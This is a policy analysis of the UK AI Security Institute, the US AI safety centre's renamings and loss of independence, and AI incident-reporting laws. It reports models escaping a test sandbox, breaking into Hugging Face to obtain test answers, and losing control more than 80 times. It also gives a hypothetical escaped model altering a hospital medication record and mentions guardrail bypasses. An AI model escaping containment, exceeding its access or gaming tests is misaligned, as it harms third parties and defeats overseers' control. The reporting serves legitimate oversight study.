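The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models that anyone can download and run. It reports on its website that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI doesn't need a company's permission to run these tests because the models are already public, but the results come too late to influence the release.

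A study of political persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025, was closer to the online information team's subject. The researchers had 19 AI models discuss more than 700 political issues with about 77,000 people in Britain, then measured how far opinions moved. Training a model specifically to persuade made it much more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make models less accurate. AISI could study propaganda this way without collecting people's posts or judging what they had said, which is probably one reason it has had much less trouble over free speech than the online information team.

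### The renaming of 2025

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In a letter to Onwurah's committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other parts of the department. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told AISI to test models from any country.

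UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle's formal statement, adds that the staff had "always focussed on" these priorities. That is not quite right, because when Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023, it promised to examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The staff may have spent most of their time on the security risks, but Kyle still removed part of the announced remit.

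There was a political case for this. A government institute that graded AI models for bias would soon have had to say which political answers were fair, and the experience of the American units had shown the political risk of doing so. The Trump administration had also just taken office, and AISI needed good relations with American companies and officials. In his letter, Kyle still gave weight to risks that come from the models themselves, without any human attacker, which a narrow reading of "security" might have excluded.

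Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that work "under the banner of security" could mean superficial checks that cleared unready systems for military use. She wanted evaluation that was "insulated from industry partnerships". Her warning about superficial checks looks less justified now, given how many weaknesses AISI has reported, but her concern about partnerships has held up better. On the day of the renaming, the government signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and AISI later expanded its own research agreement with Google DeepMind. AISI needs such contacts to do its job, but it is examining companies that its government also wants as suppliers and investors.

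### What voluntary access allows

On 16 June 2026, the House of Lords discussed how the arrangement had worked in a real case. AISI had been one of a few organisations with early access to two powerful Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to a peer quoted in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it found ways round their guardrails before launch, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said Anthropic released the model regardless, and asked whether the government would now give AISI a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch.

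The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, but neither confirmed nor disputed the peer's account of its findings. She said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves. As for new powers, she said existing sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks.

Voluntary access has a real benefit because it lets the government advise companies without needing a legal power. If the government knows weeks in advance that a model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, banks and hospitals can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same model. AISI can also tell the developer what it found, and the developer may repair it.

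The exchange also showed the limits of AISI's powers. AISI can't require a company to hand over a model for testing, set a deadline for doing so, or delay a release until the company has fixed a fault. Its findings don't oblige anyone else to act either. A hospital regulator can tell hospitals how to use AI safely, but it has no obvious authority over a San Francisco laboratory about to release a model that helps people make poisons. The minister's answer covered the use of AI in each industry, so it didn't address the danger the peer had asked about.

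The debate took place days after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. One peer complained that the government had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off foreigners. Another replied that American companies had also lost access, and that the reason was a security flaw. The minister said the models were unavailable worldwide and that Britain was in touch with the US government. So AISI's access depends on a foreign government as well as the companies. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that AISI was testing the newest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

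In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote that AISI's early access had come under threat. They still considered the institute highly effective, and credited it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, building testing tools that other organisations use, and bringing skilled people into government. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

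### AISI under Burnham

Burnham's arrival in July 2026 disrupted the government structure around AISI more than the 2024 election had, even though the same party stayed in power. Labour had left the technology department in place in 2024, but Burnham broke it up within days. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Burnham had scattered responsibility for technology across government.

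It is unclear which department AISI has formally belonged to since then. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) set out the wider reorganisation, and the old department's successor is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, writes from the Cabinet Office, which has also announced AISI's recent news. At the end of November, AISI's website still placed it in the abolished department. AISI seems to belong to the Cabinet Office now, which would be the better place for it. A business department has to attract AI companies to Britain, and if it also tested their products, it would have the kind of conflict of interest that led Labour to set up the Food Standards Agency.

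Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up both full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Nothing suggests that the government pushed her out. But it would be better for different people to hold the top technical job at a testing body and a post as political adviser to the prime minister.

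Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October Budget would give AISI an additional £120 million, alongside £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biological threats. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) combined the safety measures with help for British AI firms. A month later, the prime minister's office used a larger figure of £500 million, which covers both AI testing and cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not AISI's budget.

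On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the speed of AI progress. GOV.UK published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quoted their view that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. The directors believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control them.

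Burnham read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he wanted an international agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. AISI published the letter at Burnham's request, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

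The letter was useful to Burnham, whose plans for the G20 depend on other governments sharing his alarm, but that does not mean AISI has lost its independence. The directors kept their uncertainty in the central sentence, and the Budget had already funded AISI, so they had no obvious need to exaggerate. A better test of independence would be a letter that embarrassed the prime minister, such as one reporting that a company he had just praised was hiding test results. Burnham could lawfully have chosen not to publish such a letter, which puts AISI in the same position as Viginum.

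### Should AISI have a statute?

Labour promised before the 2024 election to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. That November Kyle said he would make their voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers, but no bill followed. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025) did not mention AISI in the written answer, *AI Security Institute*, and said that expert regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use.

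By the autumn of 2026 the government's tone had changed. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later he said in his speech that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", and ministers began to consider rules on reporting serious AI incidents. None of this committed them to a statute for AISI.

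Participants in the debate confuse a proposed statute that would give AISI powers over companies with one that would protect it from ministers. Parliament could pass either without the other.

The directors' letter strengthens the case for giving AISI powers. Access before release made sense when the main danger came from the public using a new model. If companies now use their best models internally to build the next ones, some of the risk comes well before any release, and perhaps from models that the company never sells. AISI would have to ask for access to those too, and a company in a race has more reason to refuse. The Mythos case is a simpler argument for powers because, if the peer's account is right, the company released the model even though AISI had done its job.

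Opponents of letting AISI block model launches have reasonable arguments. The minister told the Lords that AISI gets early access because developers respect it. Engineers who now discuss problems openly might send everything through lawyers if AISI could block a launch. A company could also respond to a British veto by releasing its model everywhere else first, and Britain is too small a market to prevent that. Detailed rules written in 2026 might be out of date by 2028.

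The point about market size is the most serious, and it is a reason to give AISI a modest power rather than none. A duty to give AISI a model some weeks before release in Britain, and to answer its findings in writing, would burden a company much less than a veto would. AISI would also no longer have to worry that a harsh report might delay its next invitation to test a model. Goodwill might suffer a little, but tax inspectors and aviation regulators have frank conversations with companies that they can also compel.

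In his speech, Narayan compared AISI to Britain's first four factory inspectors, appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison may be a stronger argument for giving AISI legal powers than he intended, because the act that created the inspectors let them enter a factory without the owner's consent, while AISI, which has many more experts, has no right of entry.

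The case for protecting AISI by statute is weaker in Britain than it would be in the United States, because a government with a majority can repeal a statute, though it would have to do so openly. At present a minister could decide internally to close AISI, replace its directors or stop its publications, and Burnham's reorganisation has shown how fast a prime minister can abolish a whole department. A short act could require AISI to report to Parliament and let it publish findings without a minister's approval. This would bother companies much less than new powers would, so ministers could pass it first.

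### Why both bodies survived

AISI has probably survived partly because of its expertise. It has built a team that would take years to replace, and both parties have found its advice useful. The online information team publishes too little for anyone to judge whether it is good at its work, so no one can test whether expertise has helped it survive too.

AISI has also had unusually broad political support. In the June debate, one peer praised it as a body that Sunak set up and Labour supported, and the minister welcomed the praise. De Zoete, who now helps run it under a Labour prime minister, was Sunak's adviser on AI. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency benefited from a similar cross-party appointment. The online information team had no such supporters, but the dispute over it did not follow party lines either. Its best-known critics in 2023 included Conservatives, even though their own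 government ran the team.

Secrecy kept the online information team out of the news for long periods and made it hard to campaign to close the team, because its budget, staff and cases were unknown. But secrecy also made *Ministry of Truth* so damaging when the documents came out. AISI publishes a great deal and has done better, so these bodies don't need secrecy to survive.

The simplest explanation for why both bodies survived is that Labour had no wish to close them. It had asked for tougher action on false claims about vaccines in 2020 and for binding rules on AI in 2024, and within a month of taking office it faced riots in which online falsehoods played a part. This fits Greasley and Hanretty's finding that a change of governing party made no difference to British public bodies, but gives little idea of what would happen under a party that disliked the work.

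Reform UK, the right-wing populist party led by Nigel Farage, promised in 2025 to repeal the Online Safety Act, which it called an attack on free speech. The next general election must take place by August 2029. If Reform led a government, the online information team would be an obvious target for closure, and a minister could close it quickly. AISI would be safer, because it tests AI models and has stayed away from bias and political speech since 2025. The main risk to AISI might be a government that wanted to please American AI companies. Such a government could keep the institute open but stop asking the companies for their models.

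## The US AI Safety Institute and its successors

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month that its British counterpart, AISI, began. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies.

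No statute establishes the US AI centre, so the commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress, though nobody has tried. But in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its findings. In the same months, the government began to influence when companies could release their most powerful models.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2025 | CAISI, 2025–2026 | CAISSI, since autumn 2026 |
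|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Safety of advanced AI in general | National security risks, standards, Chinese models | Safety and capabilities of advanced models |
| Leadership | Elizabeth Kelly until February 2025 | In 2026, Collin Burns for days, Chris Fall for three months, then an acting director | Acting director |
| Yearly appropriation | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million, plus a loan | $10 million |
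| Testing agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | No announced change |
| Public reports | Yes | Yes, until June 2026 | Stopped |

### From safety to standards

On 30 October 2023, Joe Biden signed an executive order directing NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced AI models. His administration announced the institute two days later to help do that work. The institute could not make companies cooperate, so it relied on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024.

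Donald Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute stayed open because the order had given tasks to NIST but had not created the institute, and NIST had separate authority to study AI under a 2020 act of Congress. But Kelly, the first director, left in February. In March, Wired reported that NIST had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted in the institute's research partners, and had asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

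Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name and mission that June. According to The Verge, the centre would focus on national security risks and on preventing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The second task is closer to trade promotion than to testing. Defending American AI companies against foreign regulators gives the centre some reason not to publish embarrassing findings about them.

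Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, called the renaming more than cosmetic. It did change the centre's mandate, but the testing work changed less. The centre kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in July 2026 its head of AI safety was still Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also gave the centre the new task of evaluating Chinese models. That September the centre reported shortcomings and security risks in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

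In May 2026, MeriTalk reported that the centre had survived the change of administration. Its narrower mandate probably helped, since few politicians object to testing whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon.

### April and May 2026

The centre's troubles in 2026 began with a quarrel between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies the centre tests. Early in the year the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to a limited group of organisations, so they could use it to look for software weaknesses.

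That month the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Burns was still being onboarded when the department picked Chris Fall instead. Transformer, however, attributed the decision to the White House, which it said removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its antipathy towards Anthropic.

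Overseeing tests of a former employer's models is a conflict of interest, but the centre could have dealt with it by keeping Burns out of decisions about Anthropic.

At about this time, Lutnick also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. This became public only in October, when The Information reported it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised that report.

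In early May the centre seemed to be growing. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the department removed a section of its website about the agreements without explaining why. The agreements seem to have continued, since in June the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) still described the centre as having voluntary agreements to test models before release, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

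### The June order on early access

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to build a system for examining new models within 60 days. The system works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of how well models can hack.
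2. The NSA's director uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a ruling while its model is still in development.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary for companies, and the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

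The order does not mention the centre, but it lists the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, among the offices that the three lead agencies had to consult. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, the signed version made two notable changes to a draft from May. It added Commerce to the consultations and cut the access period from 90 days to 30.

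Involving the NSA made sense because it knows far more about hacking than NIST does. CISA was an odder choice, because the administration's cuts had left it "in tatters", as the Brennan Center put it. The order's test covers only cyber abilities, leaving out the biological and chemical risks that NIST's AI centre examines. Some officials believed that the order gave a new group work that NIST's centre was already doing, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

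### The end of public reports

A week after the order, the Journal reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the centre was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

Some secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help attackers. But the officials halted the reports in general, and the pause continued after its stated reason no longer applied. The agencies finished the new framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the administration also declined to publish it. The reports had still not resumed in November.

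At least one exception came in July, when the centre and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The centre may have published this assessment because AISI, its British partner, could have published its own results anyway.

The first known objection from Congress came from Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd accepted that the NSA should deal with security threats, but argued that public findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

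### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone within about a day. The United States had often used export controls to keep advanced chips from China but, according to Lawfare, had never before enforced them to control access to an AI model.

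The ban followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. A White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic replied that other models already offered the same ability and that cyber defenders used it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company on this, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, and the government disclosed no specific threat.

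Lutnick partly reversed the ban on 26 June. In a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, he wrote that Anthropic now had "appropriate safeguards" for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

The centre had little influence on the ban, even though its own department imposed it. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to restore access.

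The halt on publication made this worse. The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable 5 could do anything dangerous that other models couldn't, and the centre was well placed to answer that question. The public had no way to find out whether the centre's tests supported the ban, and if they did, the government was holding back its best evidence.

A similar decision followed within weeks. At the government's request, OpenAI gave its new GPT-5.6 model to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a wider launch in July. The centre again played only a minor part. The companies' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the centre. This may partly reflect American secrecy, but it also suggests that the companies were getting more useful results from AISI in London.

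The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these decisions amount to a licensing system, despite what the June order says about voluntary access. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The argument is convincing about the pressure on companies, since OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's models off the market. But even the framework is secret, which makes the arrangement less orderly than ordinary licensing, where a company can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

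### A resignation and questions from Congress

Fall resigned on 20 July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had been in office for less than three weeks. The department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but had not done so by early November.

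On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick in a letter to explain the changes of director, the missing web pages and the blocked reports. Khanna first writes that Fall resigned and later that the White House ousted him, but press reports support only the resignation.

Khanna also complained that, according to reports, the centre's latest evaluations no longer included results on propaganda in Chinese models. The Action Plan had told the centre to test these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". If the reports were right, the administration had dropped work that it had requested and that would not normally embarrass an American president. That would make it less likely that officials were suppressing only findings that hurt the president or American companies.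 General caution, or a wish to control everything the centre released, fits the evidence at least as well.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the move to the White House

On 29 September Trump told agencies in another executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their official communications. The centre's current name follows that rule.

The same day, Trump announced a safety pact in which the heads of large AI companies promised to keep their models under control and work with outside auditors. The pact has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The centre would be an obvious body to check whether companies comply, but the administration has not said how it will check.

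Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported that it had no statute or budget and answered to Trump and Wiles. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious groups. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None comes from the Commerce Department. Ferguson was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies may hesitate to tell the Force about their failures.

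A week later The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the government makes decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

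### Hollowed out, captured or promoted?

Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others expected closeness to Trump to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The hopeful reading has some support. In the summer the centre tested models but had little effect on what happened next. If its experts had been in the room on 12 June, they might have told the president's advisers whether Fable 5 was unusual. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while serving as AISI's chief technology officer, which also suggests that a testing body can gain from a link to the head of government. But AISI kept publishing and had a large staff to support Leung. Moving three senior people out of a small centre could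 give them more influence but weaken the centre.

The evidence that the centre has been hollowed out is mixed. It has lost its permanent leadership and most of its publications. Other staff have left too, though nobody has published a count. Its appropriation has not fallen, and Transformer's sources said in July that it was still testing models and doing research as before. The centre can reasonably be described as partly hollowed out, with the greatest losses in what the public can see.

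Political capture is harder to establish. Burns's dismissal looks political if Transformer's account is right, and White House officials now control what the centre publishes. But nobody has shown that an official changed a finding, or that the centre ran a test to help Trump or hurt an opponent. In June the administration acted against Anthropic without relying on the centre, so it had little need to capture the centre. The danger is greater now because an official who reports informally to the White House can receive an instruction that leaves no record, and if the centre doesn't publish, outsiders would have nothing to compare with its earlier work.

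Government work on testing AI has meanwhile grown, but mostly outside the centre, in parts of government that are more secretive and closer to the president. The NSA, the Treasury and the White House all took on some of this work in 2026. Lewis found a similar pattern in older agencies, whose functions often continued after the agencies themselves closed. The centre itself would need at least a larger budget and a permanent director to count as growing.

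### The House bill

On 18 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would put the centre into law. The bill had support from both parties, and the House science committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring its old initials. It also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more authority.

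The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he said nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources gave a more practical reason, that a House rule barred the bill from exceeding $20 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure.

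Obernolte offered and withdrew a second amendment, which would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because a testing body depends on a small number of people whom AI companies also want to hire. With more money and the same cap, the centre could buy computing power but might have too few experts to use it.

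The Associated Press put the centre's $10 million at about an eighth of the yearly budget of AISI, the British institute, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million. Transformer also counted half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund as part of the centre's money, and calculated that AISI had almost six times as much, which implies nearly $90 million. It added that AISI had more than three times as many staff. On either budget estimate, the bill's $20 million would give the centre about a quarter of AISI's money, while Obernolte's amendment would have put the centre slightly ahead.

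The $100 million figure also appears in a much larger proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released as a draft on 4 June. The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Transformer reported that this provision had all but ended the draft's chances of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found it too broad. The separate bill for the centre does not include the provision.

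A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but nobody tried to abolish it in 2026. No provision of the bill described by Roll Call or Transformer would have stopped the White House from replacing Burns, blocking reports or changing whom the staff answer to. The Foreign Malign Influence Center had a statutory basis in 2025, and Tulsi Gabbard still moved its core functions elsewhere. To prevent a repeat of 2026, the bill would also need to require the centre to publish its reports and give the director some protection from removal.

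The bill has stalled despite the unanimous vote. AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors but no action since the committee approved the bill on 25 June. The bill will lapse when Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless the House and Senate both pass it first.

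## Agencies that collect and investigate AI incidents

Incident agencies examine what has already gone wrong, while the US AI centre and Britain's AISI look for dangerous behaviour before a model reaches the public. Governments have run such agencies for aviation and chemical plants for decades, but no Western government is known to have a full equivalent for AI. The European Union and California have offices that receive reports from AI companies, and New York will have one from January 2027, but none is set up to investigate individual accidents as crash investigators do.

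### One incident, three jobs

Suppose that in February 2027 an AI company tests how well an unreleased model can hack. The model breaks out of its test environment, gets into the computers of a hospital in Albany, New York, and changes a medication record. A nurse follows the record and gives a patient a double dose. The patient is ill for two days and then recovers.

An office that receives mandatory reports would hear about this from the company. Its staff would check the report, pass it to the police or the hospital's regulator if necessary, and perhaps ask for more detail. To do this job, the office needs a clear definition of what companies must report and a penalty for those that don't.

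An investigating body would try to find out why the incident happened. Its staff would collect the model's logs, interview the engineers and rebuild the test environment to see how the model got out. They would also examine why the hospital's system accepted the change. Months later they would publish the causes, with recommendations for both the company and the hospital. An investigation like this takes expert staff and the legal power to demand evidence.

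A body that publishes trends would record Albany as one entry among hundreds. Its analysts might notice that eleven escapes in a year went through the same piece of software, which no single company could see from its own records. They need many consistently written reports, but they usually don't need names.

A similar incident, though one that didn't involve a patient, happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test answers.

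OpenAI led the investigation of its own accident. It worked with the security firm CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, and published a 38-page report in August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The outsiders had expertise, but they took part because OpenAI had agreed to it.

Two public databases recorded the breach, the OECD's in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and one run by the non-profit AI Incident Database. Both rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly miss incidents that companies don't disclose.

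### The reporting laws

In July 2025, only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties, in Articles 55 and 73.

| | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
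|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Makers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Serious incidents | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for some severe cases | 15 days | 72 hours |
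| Who receives it | EU AI Office | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Public reporting | None required | None required | Anonymised yearly report from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised report from January 2028 |
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | In practice, December 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

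The EU's amended AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition.

Article 73 covers AI used for sensitive purposes such as hiring or border control. It was due to apply from August 2026, but EU amendments have postponed the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The same amendments let the AI Office supervise systems built by the maker of their underlying model and receive incident reports about them (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)).

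Both American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they share a definition of a critical safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, lists four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
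3. The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
4. The model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Albany case would count under the third heading because the patient fell ill. If the nurse had spotted the wrong dose, the company would have had to report the near miss only if it met the fourth heading. Many near misses would therefore go unreported under these laws. In aviation, near-miss reports are among the most useful because investigators can learn from them before anyone dies.

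If the hospital were in Lyon, the company could argue that the EU's act didn't apply, because the act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue at length about whether a model that escapes from a laboratory into a hospital is being tested in those conditions.

An AI incident report in California can be very short. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, the form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers file it through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. CalMatters (2025) reported that journalists cannot obtain the reports through records requests and that even legislators may receive redacted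 copies.

New York's office will have a useful extra power, because it can write regulations that require more information after an incident. The state can also fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. (Several federal proposals would override state AI laws, which could end both duties.)

### The first reports and the first lawsuit

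Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials decided the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, and it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or just used every means available to finish the task. Arnold and Llerena had expected this problem. They point out that officials often need a report to answer that sort of question, so it makes little sense to settle the question before requiring a report.

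OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The state's first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027 (California Office of Emergency Services, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). It may not contain much if the best-known AI accident of 2026 didn't count under the law.

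No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead used older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance to sue OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and told the affected organisations. It also said every major laboratory had the same problem.

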